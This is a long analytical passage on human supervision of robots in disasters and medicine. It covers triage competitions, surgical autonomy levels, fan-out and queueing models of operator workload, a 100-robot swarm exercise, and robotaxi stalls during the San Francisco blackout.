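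The scoring also discouraged teams from having their robots report uncertainty. In the 2025 round, according to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, a team gained four points for correctly reporting whether a casualty had severe bleeding and lost two for a wrong answer. Since the only answers were "present" and "absent", guessing at random earned one point on average, while leaving the field blank earned nothing. The injury test in the 2026 final also lowered the score for missing assessments. A robot that reported it was uncertain would often be more useful to a medic, because that casualty may need a closer look.

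In a real disaster, teams would also have no night to retrain their models. RoboScout recovered from its first day because it could retrain overnight and return to more casualties of the same general kind. Joshua Gaus, an engineer on the team, says in the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that robots miss unusual cases that were not in their training data, whereas people are good at recognising them. Pamplin says the models still have to be proven on real trauma patients, because the teams trained them mostly in simulated conditions.

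### What stayed with the medics

The medics decided which patients to go to, how to treat them and whom to evacuate first. RoboScout's software, which its developers call Morty, proposed an evacuation priority for each patient, but a medic could ignore the proposal.

Tucker (2026) describes a rehearsal in Virginia in the summer of 2026 that staged a pile-up of 13 vehicles with about two dozen casualties. Two drones and three robot dogs had 10 minutes to search the scene while two medics watched their tablets, where red pins marked people in urgent need, yellow pins less urgent cases and black pins the dead. Before the medics ran in, one of them, James Martin, read out the details and split the first two patients between them, telling his partner, "You go to 22, I'll go to 1."

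The medics made the choice, but they based it on the colours, much as officers in Dallas rely on what the drone pilots tell them. A wrong black pin may mean that nobody checks a living person until it is too late, which is worse than a wrong red pin sending a medic on a short run. It would be sensible to have a person look at the video before a black pin appears, which would take only seconds per casualty.

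Treatment was harder. Martin was cutting the clothes off a talking manikin with a severed arm, ready to apply a tourniquet, when blood burst from its upper thigh. He plugged the wound with a finger. A robot that may not touch anyone cannot remove clothing that hides a wound from its camera two metres away. In Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions*, a team member said that medics often roll a person over to check their back for blood, which the team's robots do not do.

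Finding people is easier to automate than treating them, mainly because the mistakes are easier to correct. A drone can search the same street twice, and a medic who arrives at a false alarm can move on. Treatment requires applying force to a body that moves and differs from every other body, and a mistake can cause a new injury. Some treatments are simple enough to automate, such as a shock from a defibrillator that determines whether one is needed, but most injuries in a disaster need more than one decision and more than one kind of action.

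### Whether medics would delegate triage

A medic with 50 casualties might want to hand triage over to AI entirely. In October 2025, the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and DARPA ran trials at two military sites in England to study when medics would do this. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the scientists were interested in cases with no correct answer, such as whether to treat an injured attacker or a victim first, or whether to favour someone from a similar military background when the injuries are comparable.

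The scientists first recorded how each participant made such choices, in desktop exercises and then in virtual reality. An AI then imitated a lead medic whose priorities did or did not match the participant's. Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and said whether they would trust this medic enough to delegate decisions. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

Dstl has published the trial's design but apparently not its results. Because participants did not know about the AI, even clear results would show only whether people delegate more readily to someone who shares their priorities, which is a narrower question than the one commanders face. People might hesitate more, or less, if they knew they were delegating to a machine.

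Shared priorities are also a doubtful reason for a medic to trust an AI. A medic who tends to favour soldiers from their own army may be comfortable with an AI that does the same, and patients would then lose the protection of a second opinion. Agreement about priorities is also no evidence that the AI can recognise a collapsed lung.

### Evacuating the wounded in Ukraine

Pamplin expects the next robots to physically rescue people, which requires knowing exactly what is wrong with a person before moving them. In Ukraine, soldiers have had to risk moving the wounded without knowing this, because drones make it extremely dangerous to send a crewed vehicle or a stretcher team. They use small tracked or wheeled robots that carry a wounded person lying down, sometimes inside an armoured capsule.

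Robots that evacuate wounded soldiers are mostly teleoperated, and each usually needs several people, whereas suppliers of police drones advertise several robots per person. A driver steers the evacuation robot, and somebody else often flies a drone overhead because the robot's low camera shows little of the ground ahead. Other soldiers may plan the route or maintain the radio links. If no comrade is there to help, the wounded person has to climb in alone, which many cannot do.

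In November 2025, Ukraine's First Separate Medical Battalion described the rescue of a soldier who had spent 33 days behind Russian positions with an injured leg. Six attempts to reach him had failed. On the seventh, a robot called MAUL drove about 64 kilometres in just under six hours and brought him out, although a mine damaged one of its wheels on the way. The robot's armour and its crew's persistence seem to have mattered more than any autonomy.

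One success in seven attempts does not indicate the average success rate, because this case was unusually difficult. Ukraine does not appear to have published an overall success rate for robotic evacuations. Units publicise the rescues that work, so online videos probably make these evacuations look more successful than they are. A useful record would count every attempt, including those in which the robot never reached the casualty, and note whether the person survived.

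Jamming is a particular danger for these missions because the driver needs continuous video and control. It can stop the robot in the open with a patient on board, as can hills and trees that block the signal. Crews therefore combine satellite, mobile and radio links, and sometimes use a drone to relay the signal. A fibre-optic cable cannot be jammed, but it can snag or break. More autonomous driving would reduce dependence on the link, but the robot would have to recognise craters and mines, which the driver and a drone pilot now look for together.

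### Levels of surgical autonomy

A wounded person who reaches a hospital may have to wait for a surgeon. Most surgical robots do not shorten that wait, because they need a surgeon to control them. The best-known one, da Vinci, copies the movements of a surgeon's hands at a console. It can make those movements steadier and more precise, but it still occupies a surgeon for the whole operation. If the surgeon is in another city, a lost connection can leave instruments inside the patient with nobody controlling them.

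Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy that many researchers now use:

| Level | How surgeon and robot divide the work |
|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The surgeon controls every movement, including through a teleoperated robot |
| 1: robot assistance | The surgeon keeps continuous control while the robot guides or limits the movement |
| 2: task autonomy | The surgeon starts a task, such as stitching, and the robot performs it |
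| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot proposes ways to do the task and the surgeon selects or approves one |
| 4: high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions while a doctor supervises |
| 5: full autonomy | The robot performs the whole operation without a person |

At level 3 a human is in the loop for the plan, and at level 4 a human is on the loop, supervising the robot. The scale has the same weakness as Sheridan's, since a robot may operate at one level when it cuts bone and at another when it closes the wound.

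In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee and colleagues (2024) applied a similar scale to 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 86% were at level 1 and only 6% reached level 3, which suggests that robots in ordinary operating theatres rarely have much autonomy. The scale starts at level 1, so that level probably includes teleoperated robots that Yang and colleagues would put at level 0.

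### SRT-H and the gallbladder experiment

Research systems have gone further. In 2022, Saeidi and colleagues reported that their robot STAR had sewn together the ends of intestines in living pigs, with an operator choosing among stitching plans the robot had generated. In 2025, Kim and colleagues, mainly at Johns Hopkins University, reported in *SRT-H* that a robot had carried out a longer sequence of steps without a person choosing the plan.

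The experiment covered part of a gallbladder removal. The robot had to hold the organ, clip the duct and the artery leading to it, and cut both between the clips. The researchers divided this sequence into 17 tasks. They trained the system on about 17 hours of demonstrations, containing about 16,000 movements, performed on organs taken from dead pigs.

SRT-H has two layers. The upper layer processes the camera images and issues an instruction in ordinary language, such as to grab the gallbladder. The lower layer turns the instruction and the images into instrument movements. If a movement goes slightly wrong, the upper layer issues a correction, such as to move the left arm a little to the left. A person can give the same kind of correction by voice, which would let a surgeon intervene without taking over the controls.

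The robot completed the sequence on all eight pig gallbladders in the test without human intervention. Each operation took a little over five minutes, longer than an expert surgeon would need. The robot corrected itself about six times per operation.

Eight successes are encouraging, but they don't rule out a high failure rate. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still complete eight in a row about 5% of the time. No surgeon would accept a failure rate near that. Ruling out even a 1% rate with the same confidence would take about 300 operations without a failure.

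The corrections are perhaps the most useful result, because no robot will make every movement perfectly. But SRT-H could correct a poor grip because a poor grip does little lasting damage. If it cut the wrong duct, an instruction to move left would not help. A surgical robot needs to recognise the few steps it cannot undo, and either be much more certain before taking them or ask a surgeon first.

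The organs were also outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, and no patient's blood pressure could suddenly fall. Trauma surgery would be harder still, because a bullet can damage any combination of organs and fill the view with blood. Gallbladders differ, but surgeons know roughly where the duct and artery should be. DARPA's *Surgical* announces a competition with $3.5 million in prizes for robots that assist surgeons and eventually perform complex trauma procedures independently. DARPA hopes for "infinite" surgical capacity, but for now the more realistic benefit would be a robot that closes a wound under supervision while the surgeon starts on the next patient.

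### Robots in the COVID-19 pandemic

Hospitals used robots on a large scale during the pandemic because every visit to a patient's room could spread the virus. In January 2020, the hospital in Everett, Washington, that treated the first confirmed American patient used a robot with a screen, camera and stethoscope so that a doctor could examine him from outside his room. The robot reduced the number of people exposed, but a nurse in protective clothing was still in the room to move it.

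*Applications of Robots for COVID-19 Response* (Murphy, Gandudi and Adams, 2020) collected 203 uses of ground and aerial robots from the first months of the pandemic, including police drones and laboratory robots as well as hospital machines. A person teleoperated the robot in 105 cases. In 74, the robot carried out a fixed routine, such as disinfecting a room with ultraviolet light. People could give the robot a goal and leave it to work out the details in only 24 cases. The data came largely from press and social media reports, so the counts probably overrepresent novel robots relative to the delivery carts that some hospitals had used for years.

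In 75 of the 105 cases, the purpose of teleoperation was to let a person be present at a distance, as when a doctor speaks to a patient through a robot. Greater autonomy would have defeated that purpose, so the use of teleoperation did not necessarily mean that the technology was immature.

Since then, robots have taken over more of the measuring. RoboScout's dogs, for example, can estimate a pulse without a doctor watching the video. Consultations have changed less. A doctor can still examine only one patient at a time through a robot, so if a hospital bought 20 more telepresence robots in the next pandemic, it could use only as many at once as it had clinicians available.

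## How many robots one operator can supervise

One person can run several robots only if each can work alone for part of the time. The number depends mainly on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably before it needs a person again. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with one robot, including understanding its situation.

### The basic limit

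Suppose a delivery robot works alone for 10 minutes and then needs a guard for 2. After helping it, the guard has 10 minutes before it needs help again, which is enough time to help five other robots. The guard can therefore keep six robots working. In general:

Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) attributes this formula to Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich. Adding up the guard's time gives the same answer, because each robot takes 2 minutes out of every 12, so six robots take all 12.

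The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the robots are identical, work on separate tasks and never need help at the same moment, and that the guard switches between them without delay. A robot that the guard steers continuously has a neglect time of zero, so the fan-out is one. This applies to the guard in the hospital fire while driving the camera robot, however well the other robots work alone.

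### Sixty robots and four operators

A company has sixty patrol robots and four operators. On an ordinary night, each robot works for 60 minutes between requests, and each request takes an operator 2 minutes, so one operator can supervise at most 60 ÷ 2 + 1, or 31, robots. In a crisis, requests might come three times as often and take twice as long, because the operator has to work out an unfamiliar situation.

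| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Limit per operator | Limit for four operators | Operators needed for sixty robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 60 minutes | 2 minutes | 31 | 124 | 2 |
| Requests triple | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 | 44 | 6 |
| Requests triple and take twice as long | 20 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 | 24 | 10 |

On the ordinary night, two of the four operators seem to be enough for all 60 robots, and a manager trying to save money might send the other two home. In the worst case in the table, all four operators together can supervise only 24 robots, and the other 36 have to wait or carry on without help.

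The result also depends on what a supplier counts as interaction time. If it times only the 30 seconds an operator spends typing a command, the formula gives 121 robots per operator. Including the time the operator spends looking at the video and deciding what to do lowers the figure to 31.

### How Olsen and Wood measured fan-out

Much of this looking and deciding happens in the operator's head, so nobody can time it. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) divided interaction time into four parts: checking the robots and choosing one, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem, and giving it a command. They expected the first two to take longer as the number of robots grew.

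They first tried to measure neglect time by putting simulated robots in random places and timing how long each ran before it got stuck. The measured times were too long. Real users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they gave robots short, easy goals because they did not trust them with longer ones.

The researchers measured activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. They measured fan-out by giving each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counting how many were active on average. Dividing activity time by fan-out gave an estimate of the effort each robot required.

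Their own equation is activity time divided by interaction time, without the "+1". Both versions give the same result if a robot keeps working while the operator deals with it. If it stands still during that time, as a blocked delivery robot does, one of the operator's robots is always idle. In the sixty-robot example, an operator at the limit of 31 would have 30 robots moving.

The task was to search a maze for 10 targets. Early volunteers did not try very hard, so Olsen and Wood held races for groups of eight people, with cash prizes. They used three types of robot with the same controls. The simple type stopped at any obstacle, the second bounced off obstacles, and the third planned a way around those it could see. The average fan-out was:

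| Robot | Obstacles in 22% of the maze | Obstacles in 35% of the maze | 35% obstacles and a low-resolution screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.84 | 1.46 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off them | 3.36 | 2.94 | 2.47 |
| Plans around them | 9.09 | 5.11 | 3.97 |

The planning robots had the highest fan-out in every race, but their fan-out also fell the most when the maze became more cluttered, by 44% compared with 21% for the simple robots. A hospital that bases its control-room staffing on how such robots perform in clear corridors might see a similar drop when beds and people fill them.

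Tripling the speed of the simple robots cut their fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, because they reached the next obstacle sooner. At that speed, a person could not keep even one robot moving all the time. Running robots faster in an emergency could therefore reduce the number an operator can handle. Real robots would probably do worse than these simulated ones, which never crashed or broke down.

### Waiting, switching and mixed fleets

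Later researchers tried to make the formula more realistic. A robot may lose time while the operator is dealing with it, while it queues behind other robots, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, distinguish these three kinds of waiting, which Mary Cummings and a colleague had added to the formula:

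Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

On the ordinary night in the example, an average wait of 3 minutes would lower the limit from 31 robots to 13. This limit is stricter than one based only on the operator's working minutes, because it also counts the time a robot spends waiting, when the operator may be helping another robot. It is better understood as a limit on how many robots can work acceptably well.

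*Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, says that Goodrich and colleagues added the time needed to switch between robots and allowed for robots that differ. If an operator needs an extra minute to remember what each robot was doing, the limit of 31 falls to 21.

A simple way to estimate the limit for a mixed fleet is to add up the share of the operator's time that each robot takes. A patrol robot that needs 2 minutes of help after every hour of work takes about 3%, so one operator could supervise 31 of them. A robot searching a smoky ward might need 5 minutes of help after every 5 minutes of work, which is half of the operator's time. The operator could then supervise only 15 patrol robots alongside it. An average ratio for the whole fleet would hide this difference between robots.

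### Testing the formula

Crandall and Cummings tested four ways of predicting fan-out, including the basic formula and the version with waiting times. Twelve people supervised teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots in eight-minute sessions. The robots had to collect objects from a maze and leave before it "blew up". At each object, the operator had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something on video.

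The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off. Teams of six or eight also left more robots behind when time ran out than smaller teams did. From these two results, Crandall and Cummings put the best team size at between four and six. Their score treated a lost robot as equal to one collected object, and they note that a different weighting would change the best size. If each robot were carrying a patient, even four might be too many, because losing one would matter more.

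None of the four methods predicted this range consistently. The basic formula gave higher answers when the measurements came from larger robot teams, because neglect time was longer when people had eight robots than when they had two and kept adjusting the robots' routes. Adding waiting times made the predictions more consistent but too low. A company therefore can't reliably use neglect time measured with two robots to work out how many operators it needs for sixty.

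The researchers also estimated that operators of larger robot teams were less likely to help the robot that most needed it. The formula does not reflect this problem, because it counts time spent on the wrong robot as fully productive.

Whetten and colleagues tested whether a second operator helps. In their simulation, 16 people worked alone and 32 in pairs, searching for bombs with six robots or for bombs and mines with 14. In the task with mines, pairs found 30.5 mines on average and single operators found 28, so doubling the staff found only about 9% more. The researchers suggest the gain was small because the easy mines ran out.

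However, the second operator made the work easier. In the 14-robot task, people in pairs reported less time pressure and each answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander. They also had fewer robots active per person, so they would have seemed less productive if judged only by fan-out. In an emergency, spare attention might matter more than a higher robot count, because someone also has to answer radio calls.

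A computer model by the same researchers suggested that operators could get the best results with about half their capacity free, because they could then help robots before performance dropped too far. The exact proportion depends on the model's simplified assumptions, but the result is a reason not to call the two extra operators on the company's ordinary night a waste.

### The FAA-funded study

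The FAA paid ASSURE, a university research alliance, to study how many drones one person can safely supervise. The researchers planned a simulation with human participants but replaced it with more computer modelling. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) describes models of one person supervising either up to 100 delivery drones flying independently or up to 11 drones working together to start controlled fires along a ridge.

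The models can show which kinds of event are worth testing with people, and the researchers wrote 38 unexpected events for the delivery case alone. But the models cannot establish that a real supervisor would cope with 100 drones. The delivery case also assumed predictable weather, reliable communications and surroundings that seldom change. A storm or a large fire could make all three assumptions false.

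ASSURE also reviewed about 100 earlier papers on supervising multiple drones. The studies used groups of two to 20 vehicles, and the participants generally had no drone pilot's certificate. Few studies measured safety directly, for example by counting collisions, and none was a field study of missions like those companies now propose. These studies therefore give little direct support for the ratios of one to four and one to six that the FAA has since approved.

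### The safe ratio in disaster work

In *The safe human-robot ratio* (2010), Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who studied rescue robots at disaster sites, proposed a baseline of one person for each vehicle and one for each payload, such as a camera, plus a safety officer. Under this baseline, a single robot with one camera needs three people. Whetten and colleagues cite earlier work by Murphy and Burke for a similar figure from practice, two to three operators per robot.

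Driving through rubble and looking for victims each take a person's full attention. A driver who is trying not to get stuck may miss a victim's hand at the edge of the picture. Neither the driver nor the person watching the camera can also look out for debris falling around the team. Crews of Ukrainian evacuation robots divide the work in a similar way.

The basic fan-out formula cannot describe such a robot, because even with a neglect time of zero it gives one robot per operator. For four police drones with one camera each, Murphy and Burke's baseline would require nine people, while the FAA allows some departments to use one. Part of this gap is justified, because a drone in open air can fly itself to an address, while a tracked robot in a collapsed building often cannot drive itself to the next room. It is harder to do without the people watching the cameras, so a department that wants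 one pilot for four drones should be able to explain who or what will do their work.

### A hundred robots under one commander

DARPA's OFFSET programme tested swarms of drones and small ground vehicles in mock towns. At the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one team had two trained commanders who usually took turns. The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can.

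On the main days, a single commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles, and the team added simulated ones to bring the total above 100. Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software estimated their workload every five seconds. The researchers classed 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours.

The plan that the team wrote before each mission, and could test in simulation, made this possible. It divided the vehicles into groups and gave each group a task, such as searching the outside of certain buildings. The commander then started a whole stage of the plan with one signal. On 16 November, eight planned tasks were meant to send out all 91 real vehicles, or about 11 per task. The vehicles found their own routes, and charged drones could replace those with low batteries. If the commander ordered a new search without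 naming any vehicles, software chose suitable ones nearby.

The commander therefore spent interaction time on groups instead of individual robots. Eight groups are within the range that people in the maze experiments could handle, though not always well. When the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles, the commanders had to pick them one by one, and one commander described feeling "red lined". They also had no real way to change the plan during a mission, so when something unexpected happened, they had to create new tasks by hand, which raised their workload. An emergency is likely to bring more of these surprises than a rehearsed mission.

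The low average also hides periods of frequent overload. During the first 35 minutes on 16 November, with important visitors watching, 16.2% of the estimates showed overload. The longest continuous overload, the next day, lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. At the time, the radio network kept failing, and the commander was trying to get commands through while the team switched to just 30 simulated vehicles. A small swarm that did not respond could therefore overload a commander, even though a large, responsive one was usually manageable.

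There are reasons to doubt the 3.2% figure. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of someone supervising a single large drone. This is a serious gap because the job consists largely of looking. Four of the 12 recorded shifts used only simulated vehicles. Both commanders had also helped to develop the system and spent several hours a week using it, so a newly trained guard would probably find the work harder. Even an accurate workload figure would not measure performance, since a person can feel calm and still miss something important.

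The biggest limitation for emergency work is that the robots relied on printed tags to recognise people and objects. DARPA represented civilians, enemies and bombs with AprilTags, square patterns that a camera can read easily. When a drone read a tag, software looked up its number and put the right icon on the commander's map. The commander therefore never had to decide whether a blurred shape was a child or a bag, the kind of judgement a drone pilot in Dallas had to make when telling a phone from a gun.

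Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real recognition would produce errors and uncertain results, which could increase the commander's workload. Live video might help settle doubtful cases, but they expect even a few video feeds to add work. In earlier exercises, the team had found video of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the network was slow. Indoors there was no connection. The exercise is good evidence that one person can send 100 robots to search a town, but OFFSET did not test whether one person can also judge what the robots find.

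### When the number of robots changes

Most experiments keep the number of robots fixed, but in an emergency robots break down and operators take over robots from colleagues. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied how such changes affect people. They showed 34 participants seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones flying in a group. In each clip one drone disappeared, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload.

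After a small increase in the number of drones, participants generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when the number had stayed constant. After a small decrease, they tended to rate it the same or higher, as if some of the earlier effort had carried over. For example, participants found 10 drones somewhat easier after eight than after 12. This pattern disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, but accuracy fell after those increases and improved after those decreases.

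The researchers suggest adding drones a few at a time and removing many at once. This would be sensible for a control room that can choose the size of each change. But if one of the company's four operators leaves during a crisis, the other three immediately get five more robots each, unless someone arranges a slower handover.

The evidence is weak, because the effects were modest and the paper reports no significance tests for them. Participants only watched, while a real operator also has to solve problems and give commands. As Hunt and colleagues point out, software could do most of this monitoring. But the results are a reason to doubt that an operator who can handle 20 robots after a quiet hour can also handle 20 just after losing or gaining several.

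### What a headline ratio leaves out

A ratio such as one operator to 100 robots usually counts only the person giving commands. At Fort Campbell, other people watched for danger in the field, changed drone batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes, ran the computer that passed on commands, and told the commander what to do next. Someone also walked through the launch area to reactivate drones that simulated enemies had disabled. A hospital with one operator for 100 robots would still need other people to charge the robots, free them when they got stuck, and carry them out of the way.

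The number of robots in the ratio can be misleading too, because it may refer to robots that a company owns, robots assigned to an operator, or robots doing useful work. People working alone in the bomb search had six robots but kept only about 3.5 active on average. On the visitors' day at Fort Campbell, 74 of the 91 real vehicles set out in the first 35 minutes.

Before accepting a supplier's ratio of robots to operators, a buyer should ask how long the robots worked without help and how long each request for help took, in both an average hour and the worst hour. The buyer should also ask what the operator failed to notice during the worst hour, because an operator can keep every robot moving and still miss that one has found a casualty.

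## How requests for help pile up in a crisis

On an ordinary eight-hour night, the robots in the sixty-robot example send about 460 requests for help, which take up roughly half of the four operators' time. Suppose a fire alarm then closes doors across the site and every robot sends one extra request. The night's total rises by only 13%, so a manager looking at averages would hardly notice, but the 60 extra requests all arrive in the same minute. At 2 minutes each, they take the operators half an hour to answer, and the last four robots wait 28 minutes for an operator.

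### A queue for sixty robots

The fan-out limit gives the number of robots that four operators can keep up with, but not how long a robot waits for help. Engineers estimate waiting times with queueing models. In the model for a fixed fleet, each robot works until it needs help, then sends a request and joins a single queue. The next free operator takes the oldest request. Working times and helping times vary randomly around their averages, with many short ones and a few very long ones. A waiting robot stands still and sends no new requests, so the queue cannot grow longer than the fleet.

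For sixty robots and four operators, the model gives these long-run averages:

| Situation | Average wait | Robots waiting | Robots working | Operators' time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 8 seconds | fewer than 1 | 58 | 48% |
| Requests rise by 80% | 70 seconds | 2 | 55 | 82% |
| Requests triple | 8 minutes | 16 | 40 | almost 100% |
| Requests triple and take twice as long | 36 minutes | 36 | 20 | almost 100% |

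The last two rows are easy to check by hand. When requests triple, the operators are almost never free, so they answer 2 requests a minute and each of the 60 robots gets an answer every 30 minutes on average. The robot works for 20 of those minutes and receives help for 2, so it waits for the other 8. If each request takes 4 minutes instead of 2, the operators answer only one a minute. Each robot then gets an answer once an hour, and spends 20 minutes of that hour working, 4 receiving help and 36 waiting.

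With the 80% increase, the average wait is about nine times as long as on an ordinary night. Requests arrive unevenly, and with less spare time the operators take longer to clear each cluster. A manager is more likely to overlook this increase because the fan-out limit for four operators is about 70 robots at that rate, so a fleet of 60 still seems safe, and the operators are free for almost a fifth of their time.

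These averages apply only if conditions stay the same for hours. A real crisis may end sooner, but in the worst case in the table roughly 20 robots would already be waiting after 20 minutes. The model also treats robots as getting into difficulty independently of each other, whereas a fire alarm affects many at once. Waits after such a burst are therefore longer at first than those in the table.

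### The San Francisco blackout

The best-documented case of such a burst comes from driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes also sends a remote employee a request to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers in already congested streets.

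Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. They are a form of management by consent, which causes little delay as long as somebody answers within seconds. Waymo later told the US Senate that its cars may send a request even when they can confidently proceed, so some of the backlog probably consisted of requests that the cars did not need to send.

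The city's supervisors held a hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times, and the city's first responders removed at least two of them. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

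SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that number probably counts stops, not vehicles. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts Waymo's entire Bay Area fleet at just over 800, and one car can stall at several junctions. At an earlier hearing, Waymo's lawyer refused to say how many cars had stalled, calling the number a "trade secret", according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). If there were about 1,500 stops, around 4% ended with someone fetching the car. Most of the others presumably ended when the car received an answer or found its own way out, but Waymo also declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

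Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that one city employee spent nearly an hour on hold and that police had to help move cars at four or more intersections. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers on this line. A firefighter with a car in the way was in effect competing with cars requesting confirmation at a junction. A separate team for emergency calls would have prevented this, if nobody could reassign it when requests from cars increased.

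Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with the company when the 5G network failed, while Waymo blames the number of requests. Both may have contributed, because a poor connection makes each request take longer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests another possibility. He writes that companies often have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests once these exceed capacity, and that this can cause worse delays than the shortage of staff alone.

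Smith also noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. A stalled car can stop the cars behind it, which then send their own requests, and the only useful response may be to move the car at the front. The queueing model leaves this out because it assumes that a waiting robot does no harm except by standing idle.

Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups. It has since given the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It told the supervisors that it had also trained its hotline staff further and set up a system for ranking problems by priority. These changes address the last crisis well, but Philip Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, was concerned about future ones. He said in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San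 Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

Koopman has a point, because an earthquake could put out the traffic lights, damage roads and cut the mobile network at once. A car with information about the power cut would still have to deal with rubble. Waymo has not published evidence of how well its cars and staff would handle that combination.

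### Seventy people for three thousand cars

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they staff remote assistance. Aurora (2026) and the six others replied, but only Waymo gave the total number of people on duty. Waymo has about 70 people working at a time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per person. About half work in the United States and half in the Philippines. The specialists who deal with collisions, police and towing are all in the United States, so no more than about 35 are on duty at once.

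The ratio alone does not prove that Waymo has too few people, because its staff work from a common pool instead of watching particular cars. Each person answers one request, usually within seconds, and is then free to take another. Waymo also says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers.

A rough calculation shows how requests could have piled up during the blackout even if all 70 people had dropped every other city and served only the 800 or so cars around San Francisco. Each person would have had 11 or 12 cars. At an assumed 20 seconds per request, they could have answered each car about once every four minutes, and a car in a blacked-out district may reach several dark signals in that time. Not every signal would have led to a request, but many requests probably took longer than 20 seconds.

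A better estimate would need the number of requests per car, which all seven companies refused to disclose, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Companies have a reasonable interest in hiding such figures from competitors, but without them a city cannot judge whether 70 people are enough for an ordinary evening, let alone an earthquake.

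### Other mass stoppages in 2026

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report published 100 days later, puts the number at 80 to 100 and says the cars stopped because they had lost their connection to Baidu's servers. Other drivers rear-ended some of them. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. The emergency button and the telephone in the car brought no useful help, and traffic police had to get people out.

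Operators were overloaded after the Wuhan cars stopped, when passengers in dozens of cars needed help at once. Slow answers from operators had not caused the cars to stop. A company can therefore prevent a backlog of questions from its vehicles and still face one from their passengers. Baidu's service in Wuhan closed for more than three months. By late July, China was again authorising robotaxis, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026).

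San Francisco had another jam on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks show and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes robotaxis at one junction queuing behind a disabled one instead of driving around it, with the queue reaching back into the Presidio, a large park. The update Waymo had made after December did not help because there was no power cut this time. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), and Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, reports a proposal for federal ones.

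Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports that floods in November stalled several more Waymo cars in San Francisco, but this does not seem to have been a mass stoppage.

### What carries over to security and medical fleets

No security or hospital fleet appears to have had a documented failure on this scale, perhaps because few are large enough. But the cause of the San Francisco backlog could easily occur in a hospital. A supplier might program a hospital's first five delivery robots to ask for confirmation at every closed fire door, since a guard can answer five questions quickly. If the hospital later has 60 robots and nobody reviews the rule, one alarm produces 60 questions.

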